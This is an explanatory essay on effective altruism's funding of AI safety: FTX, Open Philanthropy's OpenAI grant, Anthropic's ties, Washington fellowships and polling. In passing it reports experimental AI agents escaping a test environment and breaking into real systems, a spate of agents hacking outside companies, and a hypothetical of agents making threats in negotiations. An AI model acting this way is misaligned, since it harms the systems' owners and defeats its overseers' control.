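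Correct forecasts of AI capability are still relevant to the risk of harm. Suppose that in 2015 someone saw a 10% chance of extremely capable AI within 20 years, and a 10% chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe if it were built. She therefore put the overall risk at 1%. If she now thinks extremely capable AI is almost certain, her estimate rises to nearly 10%, even though she has learned nothing new about how such AI would behave.

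The track record doesn't help estimate the other 10%, the chance that capable AI turns out to be catastrophic. Many technological optimists also predicted rapid progress, but they expected it to bring abundance. They were just as right about capability, so being right about that isn't evidence for either side's view of harm. Skill in one kind of forecasting also doesn't always carry over to another. Effective altruists ran forecasting platforms and studied unlikely disasters, yet most of them did not foresee the collapse of one of their largest donors.

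The critics' forecasts need the same test. In 2024 Metcalf told Hendrix that the future of AI would be "much more mundane" than the visions of superintelligence, and progress since then has made that less convincing. Ahmed argued that laws against AI-assisted bioweapons might guard against something that would never have happened, since instructions have been online for decades. A few years without an attack wouldn't prove that forecast right, because any safeguards that governments and companies add might have prevented one.

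Smaller forecasts with deadlines would be easier to judge. Safety researchers and their critics could each estimate the chance that, by the end of 2028, criminals will use AI agents to steal more than $100 million in one attack, or that a court will find that an AI system wrongly denied benefits to thousands of people. A few dozen such questions would make it clearer which group understands harm better, at least harm short of human extinction. The organisers could pay participants for the accuracy of the whole group instead of their individual rank, so nobody would gain by keeping useful information private.

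## Why do some people who work on AI distrust the movement?

A researcher could accept every forecast the movement has made about AI and still not want its money because of how effective altruists have behaved. They took a fortune from a man who turned out to be a fraudster, made grants to their friends, helped AI companies they were worried about, and have sometimes been reluctant to say who belongs to the movement. Each complaint is based on a documented case and has an answer, though some answers are much better than others.

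### The fraud at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried said he went into finance to make a fortune he could give away, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, ran an advertising campaign about that intention. From 2021 FTX gave about $190 million to philanthropic causes and $93 million to political ones, according to *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, an essay on the EA Forum. The exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, and in 2024 a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

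How much AI research lost depends on what one counts. The New York Times found that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations, as the newsletter article *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* reports. Of that, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, for which FTX received non-voting shares. The remaining sum of more than $30 million is close to what FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had earmarked for AI safety. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) reports that by mid-2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which 76, worth $20 million, were for AI.

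The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to hand out as they saw fit, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Sixty of the 76 AI grants were made this way. Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of a language model, got $5 million. More than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for a summer of study or research, mostly on AI safety. Another $100,000 went to prizes for essays criticising effective altruism.

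After the bankruptcy, these grantees learned that their grants might belong to FTX's customers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, had received $1.25 million. ARC concluded in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to customers or creditors, and it later returned the grant, less its legal and administrative costs. This was fairly easy for ARC because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters ready to replace it. ARC acknowledged that the choice was harder for groups that had already spent their grants.

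FTX's new managers went to court for information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*. They also sued the Center for Applied Rationality for $5 million. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Donation Clawback Lawsuit Must Be Tossed, Nonprofit Says* reports that the center asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the money had never been part of the bankrupt estate. A court-appointed examiner found that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them, according to the forum post *FTX Examiner Report*. The estate also sold nearly 30 million Anthropic shares, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*.

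Effective Ventures made the largest repayment on record by any of the movement's own institutions. It was a pair of British and American charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. In *EV updates*, Robinson (2023) announced that the charities had paid back $26.8 million, everything they received from FTX in 2022. They had also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, read tens of thousands of documents and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. The former federal prosecutor who led the investigation confirmed this in a comment. He added that only four people had known, according to the three insiders who testified for the prosecution at Bankman-Fried's trial.

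Effective Ventures did not publish the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders have to rely on the summary. *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report on the British charity by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, gives more detail. One trustee was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. It was not always clear whether they were acting for the charity or for its donor. The charity gave trustees no training on conflicts of interest, and only began asking new trustees about possible conflicts in October 2022, a month before the collapse. The Commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests, and it credited the other trustees with moving quickly to protect the charity's money.

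The published findings are reassuring about whether the movement's leaders knew of the crime, but they do less to answer the more common complaint, that the leaders vouched for Sam Bankman-Fried when they should have looked at him more closely. Defenders can point out that professional investors valued FTX at $32 billion and had more reason than any charity to check its accounts. That seems a fair defense of not checking the accounts, but the movement also supplied the story that FTX used in its advertising, while the investors supplied only money. Robinson himself wrote that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern, and a later post, *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, admits to mistakes that harmed the community.

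Effective Ventures also decided to break itself up and turn its projects into separate legal entities. A scandal at one should now do less damage to the rest, but the split doesn't make any of them less dependent on a few very rich donors.

### Friends on both sides of a grant

In 2017 OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old, asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger deal, in which it would give $10 million a year for three years, for OpenAI to spend as it liked, and Holden Karnofsky would join the board and help oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence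 on the outcome than any group that worked only on safety.

According to a disclosure at the end of the same page, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Open Philanthropy wanted to get close to a company at the forefront of AI, and it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI. The choice looks prescient now, but a donor would normally want such advice from people who don't work for one of the companies being recommended.

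Open Philanthropy's best defence is that it published all this itself. It also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations before it made the grant, and in 2017 so few people understood both machine learning and its risks that most of them knew each other. A grantmaker who knows an applicant socially learns a lot that she couldn't learn from an application form, but she learns it about only that applicant. A stranger might also have bargained harder, for instance over a board seat that would outlast the grant.

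The defence from openness weakened soon afterwards, because from August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures on its grant pages and handled them internally. There may be good reasons for this, since the disclosures concerned people's private lives, but readers can't check later grants in the same way.

Shares raise a different problem from friendship because they give a funder a financial stake in one company's success. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million, and Bankman-Fried led its second, which raised $580 million. Macroscopic Ventures, under its earlier name, invested in both, according to the EA Forum. Macroscopic also endowed the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), and Dario Amodei was one of the proposed trustees. It remains a large funder of this kind of work and made about $30 million in grants in 2025, according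 to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*.

Suppose researchers with a Macroscopic grant find that Anthropic's agents start making threats when a negotiation goes badly, and they want to recommend that companies hold such agents back for a year. If Macroscopic still owns its Anthropic shares, publishing could reduce the money available for their next grant. The researchers could work this out without anyone at Macroscopic saying anything, and might decide to study another company's agents.

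This case is hypothetical, and nothing on record suggests that Macroscopic's holdings have changed a grant or a finding. Macroscopic is also a nonprofit, so a profit on Anthropic can pay for more research instead of going to owners. CAIF is probably in a stronger position than most grantees because it began with a large funding commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which has depended heavily on Macroscopic, would find it harder to publish something its donor didn't like. Macroscopic could remove most of the worry by publishing the size of any stake it still has in Anthropic and letting people with no stake decide on grants that concern the company.

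### Did safety money speed up AI?

Gebru accused effective altruists of fuelling a race to build harmful systems. People who fear an AI catastrophe make a similar charge, which is more awkward for the movement because they share its goals. They say that money and talent meant for safety helped create the companies now racing each other.

One participant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* reviewed correspondence from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky about the OpenAI grant. This participant put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at effectively zero, and thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised its next round of funding before 2019 or that its first backers would have given more.

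A critic in the same discussion replied that research is partly luck. Imagine that OpenAI draws balls from an urn at $1 million each, and one in a hundred is a winner, meaning a model impressive enough to bring in a big investor. A grant of $30 million buys 30 extra draws. How much they matter depends on how many draws OpenAI could afford anyway:

| Other money available | Chance of a winner without the grant | Chance with the grant |
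|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 26% | 45% |
| $300 million | 95% | 96% |

OpenAI's original backers had in theory promised up to $1 billion, which would make the $30 million grant almost irrelevant. The defender also thought the urn was a bad analogy, because investors will often pay for a good story and some smaller successes. On balance, the money itself probably did little to speed up AI development.

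Its endorsement may have had a greater effect. The best-known funder of AI safety had called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned", which could have reassured researchers deciding whether to work there. A contributor to *Sam Altman Open AI Discussion Thread* complains that effective altruists gave Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, money and credibility without good enough reason to trust him. The contributor says they then mostly refrained from criticising him until the board fired him without warning.

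That happened in November 2023. All the outside directors had ties to effective altruism, according to VentureBeat, but Altman was back within days and most of the directors who had removed him left. If Open Philanthropy's aim in 2017 was lasting influence over OpenAI, it failed. Karnofsky has described a more modest aim. In an interview quoted in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, he said the board seat was meant to last a few years and help with governance at a crucial early stage. The defender in the other discussion says Karnofsky did get OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but concedes that it is hard to show what difference one director makes.

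A fixed commitment to safety work can also become a smaller share of a company's resources as the company grows. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. A commenter in the discussion that quotes Karnofsky noted that the computing power used for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a fifth of what OpenAI had in 2023 would be less than a tenth of 1% of what it would have in 2027.

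The movement played a larger role in Anthropic, since the company's first big investors included Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. The usual defence is that venture capitalists would gladly have invested instead, and would not have spent their profits on AI safety. That could be true of Anthropic, whose founders had led important work at OpenAI.

But the same argument would excuse investing in almost any popular company, however dangerous. It also leaves out what the founders gained from backers known for caution, which venture capitalists could not have given them.

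Talent is harder to classify than money. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. His work could make Claude safer, but it could also make Claude more popular and so strengthen Anthropic in the AI race. Some of Anthropic's staff have concluded that the race is the bigger problem. The Standard reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Days later Dario Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing down.

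The disagreement is about whether a safety-minded company improves its rivals' behaviour more than it speeds up their AI development. Both effects are plausible, and nobody can observe how the past five years would have gone without Anthropic to compare them.

Mechanize, a more recent case, differs in that no safety funder paid for it. Several former Epoch AI employees, including one of its founders, started the company in 2025 to speed up the automation of work. Open Philanthropy had long been one of Epoch's funders. A campaigner for a pause in AI development publicly called one of Mechanize's founders a traitor. He answered that the company had its own investors and would make no meaningful use of tools or data from his old job. He had also argued for years against slowing AI down, so he had not really misled anyone about his views.

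The word "traitor" seems unfair given those facts. The funders still have a reason to feel let down, since people take what they have learned with them when they leave. Some effective altruists worried that funders would now avoid forecasters who disagree with them about the danger. That would hurt a community that already hears too little disagreement.

### How openly does Anthropic describe its ties?

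In a March 2025 Wired article about Anthropic, two of the company's senior people played down any connection with effective altruism. In response, a pseudonymous forum user, burner2 (2025), listed links between the company and the movement in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*. When the company went public, Shultz (2026) added more in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, drawing partly on a New York Times investigation.

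| Person | Public statement | Earlier link |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Said in 2023 that he was not an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it" | Was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog in 2010 |
| Daniela Amodei, president | Said in 2025 that she was "not the expert" and did not identify with "a bit of an outdated term" | Had a wedding website in 2017 that described her and Karnofsky as "both excited about effective altruism" |
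| Amanda Askell, early employee | Said in 2025 that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but "it's not a theme of the organization" | Was the 67th person to sign the pledge, and was once married to William MacAskill |

Some of the three statements are more misleading than others. Dario Amodei's seems fair enough, since he admitted his sympathy for the movement at the same time. He was certainly an early supporter, and probably signed the pledge before the movement had a name. In his GiveWell post he was deciding whether to give $10,000 to a group fighting tuberculosis in adults or one vaccinating children in Africa, and he guessed that an adult's death was two or three times as bad as an infant's. Shultz finds such arithmetic alienating, though an effective altruist would find it normal.

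Askell was talking about the company's culture, and a pledge or a former marriage is weak evidence about that. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can in theory exercise significant control over Anthropic, is better evidence against her claim. burner2 lists three members as of March 2025: Zachary Robinson, who by then ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of GiveWell, and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported. The Wired article gives no indication of these connections.

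Daniela Amodei's statement is the hardest to defend. Her husband, Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell and had joined Anthropic two months before the article appeared. She may have changed her mind in eight years, and the collapse of FTX gave everyone a reason to drop the term, but then the candid answer would have been that she used to be keen on effective altruism and no longer was.

Neither critic is neutral. Shultz is openly hostile to the movement, and burner2 lists connections without saying how many of Anthropic's staff have none. Any company founded by AI safety researchers in 2021 would have had many such connections. Anthropic also has ordinary commercial reasons to avoid being identified with a movement that American officials attack. These reasons help explain the statements but don't fully excuse them, particularly since many employees plan to give some of their shares to charity and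 some reportedly favour groups connected with the movement.

### Sharing the worry but not the name

Many people take severe risks from AI seriously but don't want to be called effective altruists. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the US Defense Department and co-founder of Gladstone AI, told VentureBeat in early 2024 that the risks were clear and that moving fast and breaking things was reckless. He stressed that Gladstone had taken no philanthropic money, and said that defence officials were working on AI long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists'" arrived in Washington. For someone like Beall, being called an effective altruist gives the movement credit for work he did independently and makes his advice look like a donor's.

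Others accept part of what the movement says about AI and dislike the rest. Ian Bremmer, the founder of the political risk firm Eurasia Group, thought it was wrong to dismiss calls to protect AI models from theft as a cynical business move. But he had seen very little work from effective altruists on how the normal use of AI affects society and children's development. He said every other risk looks small once people are discussing the end of the world. A researcher who agrees with him can work on catastrophic risks and still not want to be called an effective altruist, because the label suggests she cares about nothing else.

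Since FTX collapsed, people who call themselves effective altruists have also had to answer for the conduct of strangers. The label is also a less reliable guide to someone's views on AI than one might expect. The Mechanize founder who wants faster AI still calls himself an effective altruist, while many people who want to slow it down do not.

It is harder to say whether researchers in cooperative AI share this distrust. VentureBeat also spoke to Yoav Shoham, who is well known for his research on multi-agent systems and co-founded AI21 Labs. He said he and his company were outsiders to the movement and saw in it both "thoughtful attention to responsible use of AI" and "less grounded fear-mongering". But he was speaking as a competitor of Anthropic, and about warnings of AI risk rather than who funds research on cooperation, so his remark doesn't show what CAIF's grantees think.

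Those grantees would have reasons to keep any doubts to themselves, because the field has few other funders and CAIF's advisers are often their colleagues. Their silence could therefore mean either contentment or caution. An anonymous survey would help tell the two apart, if someone outside the movement ran it and included applicants whom CAIF had turned down. The questions could cover whether respondents had ever changed a proposal, held back a criticism or left a funder's name out of a talk.

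Of these, the advice Ahmed saw on forums to hide links to the movement matters most for trust. It makes people who truthfully say they have no such links harder to believe. A researcher who declines to call herself an effective altruist doesn't mislead anyone as long as she says who pays her.

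## Why did the movement become a political target in the United States?

Effective altruist donors fund people in government as well as researchers. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen people who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. By September 2026, the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism by name, after disputes over military AI and how fast companies should develop the technology.

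### Fellows, think tanks and an executive order

The money for the fellows passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022. Horizon trains people with technical knowledge and pays them while they work for a host, so a senator gets an expert at no charge. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were working on AI legislation with the Senate's majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow covering AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to get a licence before developing advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

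In spring 2023 Open Philanthropy also gave $15.5 million to RAND, a think tank that advises the government, for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, could spend the money as he saw fit. That April a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to a network of policy groups, saying he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet, and RAND said this was because the proposal wasn't final. In September Matheny joined the trust that oversees Anthropic.

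That December Politico reported that RAND staff had written substantial drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI, especially the section that made companies report on how they trained and tested their most powerful models. RAND described its part as initial recommendations for some provisions. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, wrote to Matheny about the report in a letter the committee published (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate panel a few weeks earlier. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

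The order is the best-documented case of a group funded by the movement affecting American policy. The grants may not have been decisive, since Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House and officials there would probably have listened to them anyway. The influence didn't last, because Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### How a contract dispute turned into a campaign

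The administration's quarrel with effective altruism started with a contract with Anthropic. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). On 27 February 2026, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. In his post, reproduced on the forum page *Department of War*, he accused Anthropic of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to coerce the military. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, called Dario Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex".

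The dispute raises a serious question about whether a company that sells software to an army should have a say in how the army uses it. Michael thought only the law should limit the military. But someone who had never heard of effective altruism could refuse the same two uses, so mentioning the movement adds little to the argument.

The broader campaign came in September, after Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with his warning about AI companies. On the 12th, Amodei published his essay in favour of slower development, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes how the administration responded within days. Trump called fears of an AI takeover "a hoax", and the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety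 came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, accused groups linked to the movement of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) quotes Hegseth's remark alongside these, although he had made it seven months earlier about a contract.

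Later that month a memo by an outside Trump adviser circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that the adviser accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". This is a hostile description of views that some effective altruists hold. Singer argued that a child's distance from us doesn't change our duty to help, and some members care about the welfare of shrimp. A politician elected to serve Americans has some reason to object to the first view, but neither view is relevant to whether AI is dangerous.

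### The argument against the donors

One argument against the movement's influence is that voters can remove a senator but not the foundation that pays the senator's AI expert. The same foundation may also fund the think tank that briefs the expert and the researchers the think tank cites. If so, the senator hears one donor's concern from three sources and may mistake it for a consensus.

Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, compared AI safety advocates to Marxist-Leninists, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). In his view, both claim special knowledge of where humanity is heading and conclude that an enlightened few must restrict everyone else for their own good.

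The resulting rules could also favour large companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime. For example, a licence that cost $5 million in tests and legal work would use up half the money of a start-up with $10 million, but only 0.05% of the money of a company with $10 billion. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the rules would cover only the most powerful models, and so would burden OpenAI and Anthropic rather than small companies. Who is right depends largely on where Congress sets the threshold, though even a high one could hamper a start-up just as it became big enough to compete. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners", which is evidence against the idea that the donors' allies had designed it for his company.

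The administration's main argument is that a pause in AI development would shrink the American lead over China. If American companies are eight months ahead and pause for six while Chinese companies continue, the American lead falls to two months. But many effective altruists also support export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. If the resulting shortage halved the speed of Chinese progress, the same pause would leave a five-month lead.

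Some of Horizon's fellows worked on these controls. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, one supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Jim Banks, a Republican senator who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The network therefore seems to care about competition with China, but a pause that China didn't join would still reduce the United States' lead.

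### Were the fellowships unusual or secret?

Funded fellowships are common in Washington. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in government, and TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund congressional fellows. AI companies supplied roughly 35% of the money for one of the association's AI fellowships.

The programme was also public knowledge. Open Philanthropy had openly invited applications and named congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks as possible hosts. A profile in The Chronicle of Philanthropy identified Open Philanthropy as Horizon's first funder. Lazzaro's (2023) description of the influence as covert, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, was therefore too strong.

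But legislative aides couldn't tell from a public advertisement who was paying a colleague. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group, but Levine wouldn't tell Politico how much it had spent on fellows since then. Both organisations said they didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. However, Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that it would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also saying that it valued ideological diversity.

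Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, proposed that fellows not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. This would prevent conflicts of interest, but it could keep many AI fellows from working on AI, whoever funded them. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so Horizon had not favoured the Democrats. Neither Politico nor the Examiner showed that a fellow had changed a bill.

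### Does the public share the worry?

Many Americans outside effective altruism also fear AI. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026. The table combines results from The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) and Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*.

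| Respondents' view of AI destroying humanity | Share |
|---|---|
| It will almost certainly happen | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% |
| Moderate risk | 26% |
| Very low risk | 15% |
| No risk | 7% |
| Unsure | 15% |

The parties differed little, with 61% of Republicans and about 70% of Democrats seeing at least a moderate risk. "Moderate" is vague, though, so one respondent may have meant a 1% chance and another 30%.

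Nolan and Forlini suggest that hostility to AI grew after the administration began its campaign. This poll can't show that, because it ended on 15 September, when the campaign had barely begun. It also came just after Coxon's and Amodei's warnings, which may have raised the figures. But many people were already worried before the summer. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

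Later polls also found widespread concern. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. More people feared what humans would do with AI (52%) than what AI agents would do on their own (33%), so the public isn't just repeating the movement's best-known fear. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% held that view in October.

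The worry is therefore not a fringe belief. But the movement's members had spent years spreading it, so the polls can't show how many people would have held it without the movement. They also can't show whether it is justified.

### Did the movement organise the alarm?

In autumn 2026, the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI development. Its detailed account begins on 21 July, when OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test environment and broken into real systems. A week later, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, organised with support from the nonprofits Guidelight and Encode AI, that called for slower automated AI development. In August, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the July incident. Coxon's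 resignation and Amodei's essay followed. The Review linked the people involved to effective altruism through their jobs, donors, forum accounts and relationships.

Other records make it possible to check some of these links.

| The Review's claim | What other records show |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, who led METR's first parent organisation, once lived with Dario Amodei | Open Philanthropy disclosed this in 2017 |
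| Redwood's donors include Coefficient Giving | Coefficient's records, under its old name, confirm this |
| One investigator had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which Macroscopic Ventures funds | The centre's own reviews confirm the funding |
| Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute | He was one of several founders, and Max Tegmark is its president |
| An organiser of the letter was a director at a charity that got $17.9 million from FTX's fund | By the Review's own dates he was there from 2024, more than a year after FTX failed |
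| Two congressmen took donations from Anthropic | Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such totals come from employees or political action committees |

The links to the movement's donors hold up, while the errors and omissions make the network look tighter or more sinister than it is.

Even accurate links of this kind are weak evidence of coordination, because most of the field's philanthropic money came from one foundation, Good Ventures. The Review examined four groups and found ties for all of them. If 90% of AI safety groups have at least one tie of the kinds the Review counts, four groups that had never spoken to each other would all have one about 66% of the time, so this result would be unsurprising even without a plan.

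The same method could implicate the Review, because Peter Thiel co-founded both the newspaper and Palantir, whose technology chief was attacking effective altruism in September. That would be a poor reason to conclude that Palantir ordered the article. Thiel was also an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, so the same reasoning would link him to both sides of the dispute.

The timing of Coxon's resignation is better evidence. According to the Review, the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread from a new account with no followers. Three accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes, including one belonging to Encode's general counsel. Coxon had evidently arranged the interview in advance, and some campaigners may have known about it. Such arrangements are common when someone resigns publicly, though, and they don't connect him to the August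 investigation or to Amodei, whose company he was accusing of gambling with people's lives.

A premeditated effort would also need a plan, but the Review cited no messages about timing, no shared drafts and no grant for a particular announcement. It called the July incident "standalone", whereas Curi and Caputo describe a spate of episodes in which AI agents hacked outside companies. Those episodes gave people a reason to respond at the same time without coordinating.

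A better investigation would also have included people with the same ties who stayed silent or opposed a slowdown, such as the Mechanize founder who still calls himself an effective altruist. The Review has a point about independence, though, because some of the people behind the letter, the investigation and the resignation share donors and friends.

### Similar complaints, opposite policies

AI ethics scholars had made some of the administration's arguments three years earlier. Raji told Politico that the people Open Philanthropy funded were "so homogenous in their ideology". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected that the network was placing people around Washington while its conflicts of interest stayed hidden. He also feared that Congress would give AI only one burst of attention and use it on "speculative science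 fiction".

Both scholars wanted the government to address the harm that existing AI systems do, such as the bias, misinformation and threats to privacy that Raji listed. But Cruz treated efforts against misinformation as censorship and called federal AI safety standards "woke". The Trump administration wanted to prevent any AI regulation. If its campaign discredits "AI safety" as a whole, it could also make it harder to pass laws that Raji would probably support, such as one against biased hiring software.

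### What the attacks have changed

Anthropic has suffered the clearest damage. The Pentagon formally notified Congress in March that the company was a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). A California judge had ruled for Anthropic by then, but a federal appeals court in Washington had not yet decided a second case.

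It is hard to say how much hostility to effective altruism contributed to this. The contract dispute came first, but The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports that Michael also said Claude's built-in "policy preference" would "pollute" the supply chain. He was therefore objecting to the values Anthropic trains into Claude as well as to the company's terms of sale.

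Reports of the September campaign mention no researcher who lost a job or grant over links to the movement, and no public body that ended a programme because of them. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that in November Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the movement was "on an up", citing attendance at its October conference in New York, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Less visible effects are possible, since an official who decides not to hire a former Horizon fellow doesn't have to say why.

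## Who sets the priorities now?

Effective altruism's donors are spending more than ever, but AI companies and governments now pay for much of the work on AI safety too. Anthropic's founders and staff have also promised to give charities shares worth far more than the movement has given away so far. The Trump administration attacked effective altruism as though its donors ran AI safety.

### Who pays for AI safety research?

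Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is still the field's biggest philanthropic funder. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

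Some of this growth may come from new donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than double the previous year's amount. That figure covers all its causes, including global health. The *ai safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient's total giving that year at around $1 billion, so roughly four-fifths still came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

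The table sets Coefficient beside two smaller funders and a 2026 call for research on groups of AI agents.

| Source of money | Latest figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million in 2025 | Money it directed, largely as an adviser to other donors |
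| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million in 2025 | Grants on conflict, misuse of AI by malevolent people, and AI welfare |
| Call for research on many agents | Up to $10 million | One round of grants lasting one or two years |

Adding these figures up would be a mistake, because a commitment may cover several years, and an adviser and a donor can both count the same grant. Macroscopic's figure also includes the welfare of AI systems, which many people wouldn't call safety. Some published totals are projections. The *ai safety funder bulletin* notes that a figure on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of the year to $266 million in June, and doubles the increase to estimate a full year. The resulting estimate of $354 million assumes that the second half of the year will match the first.

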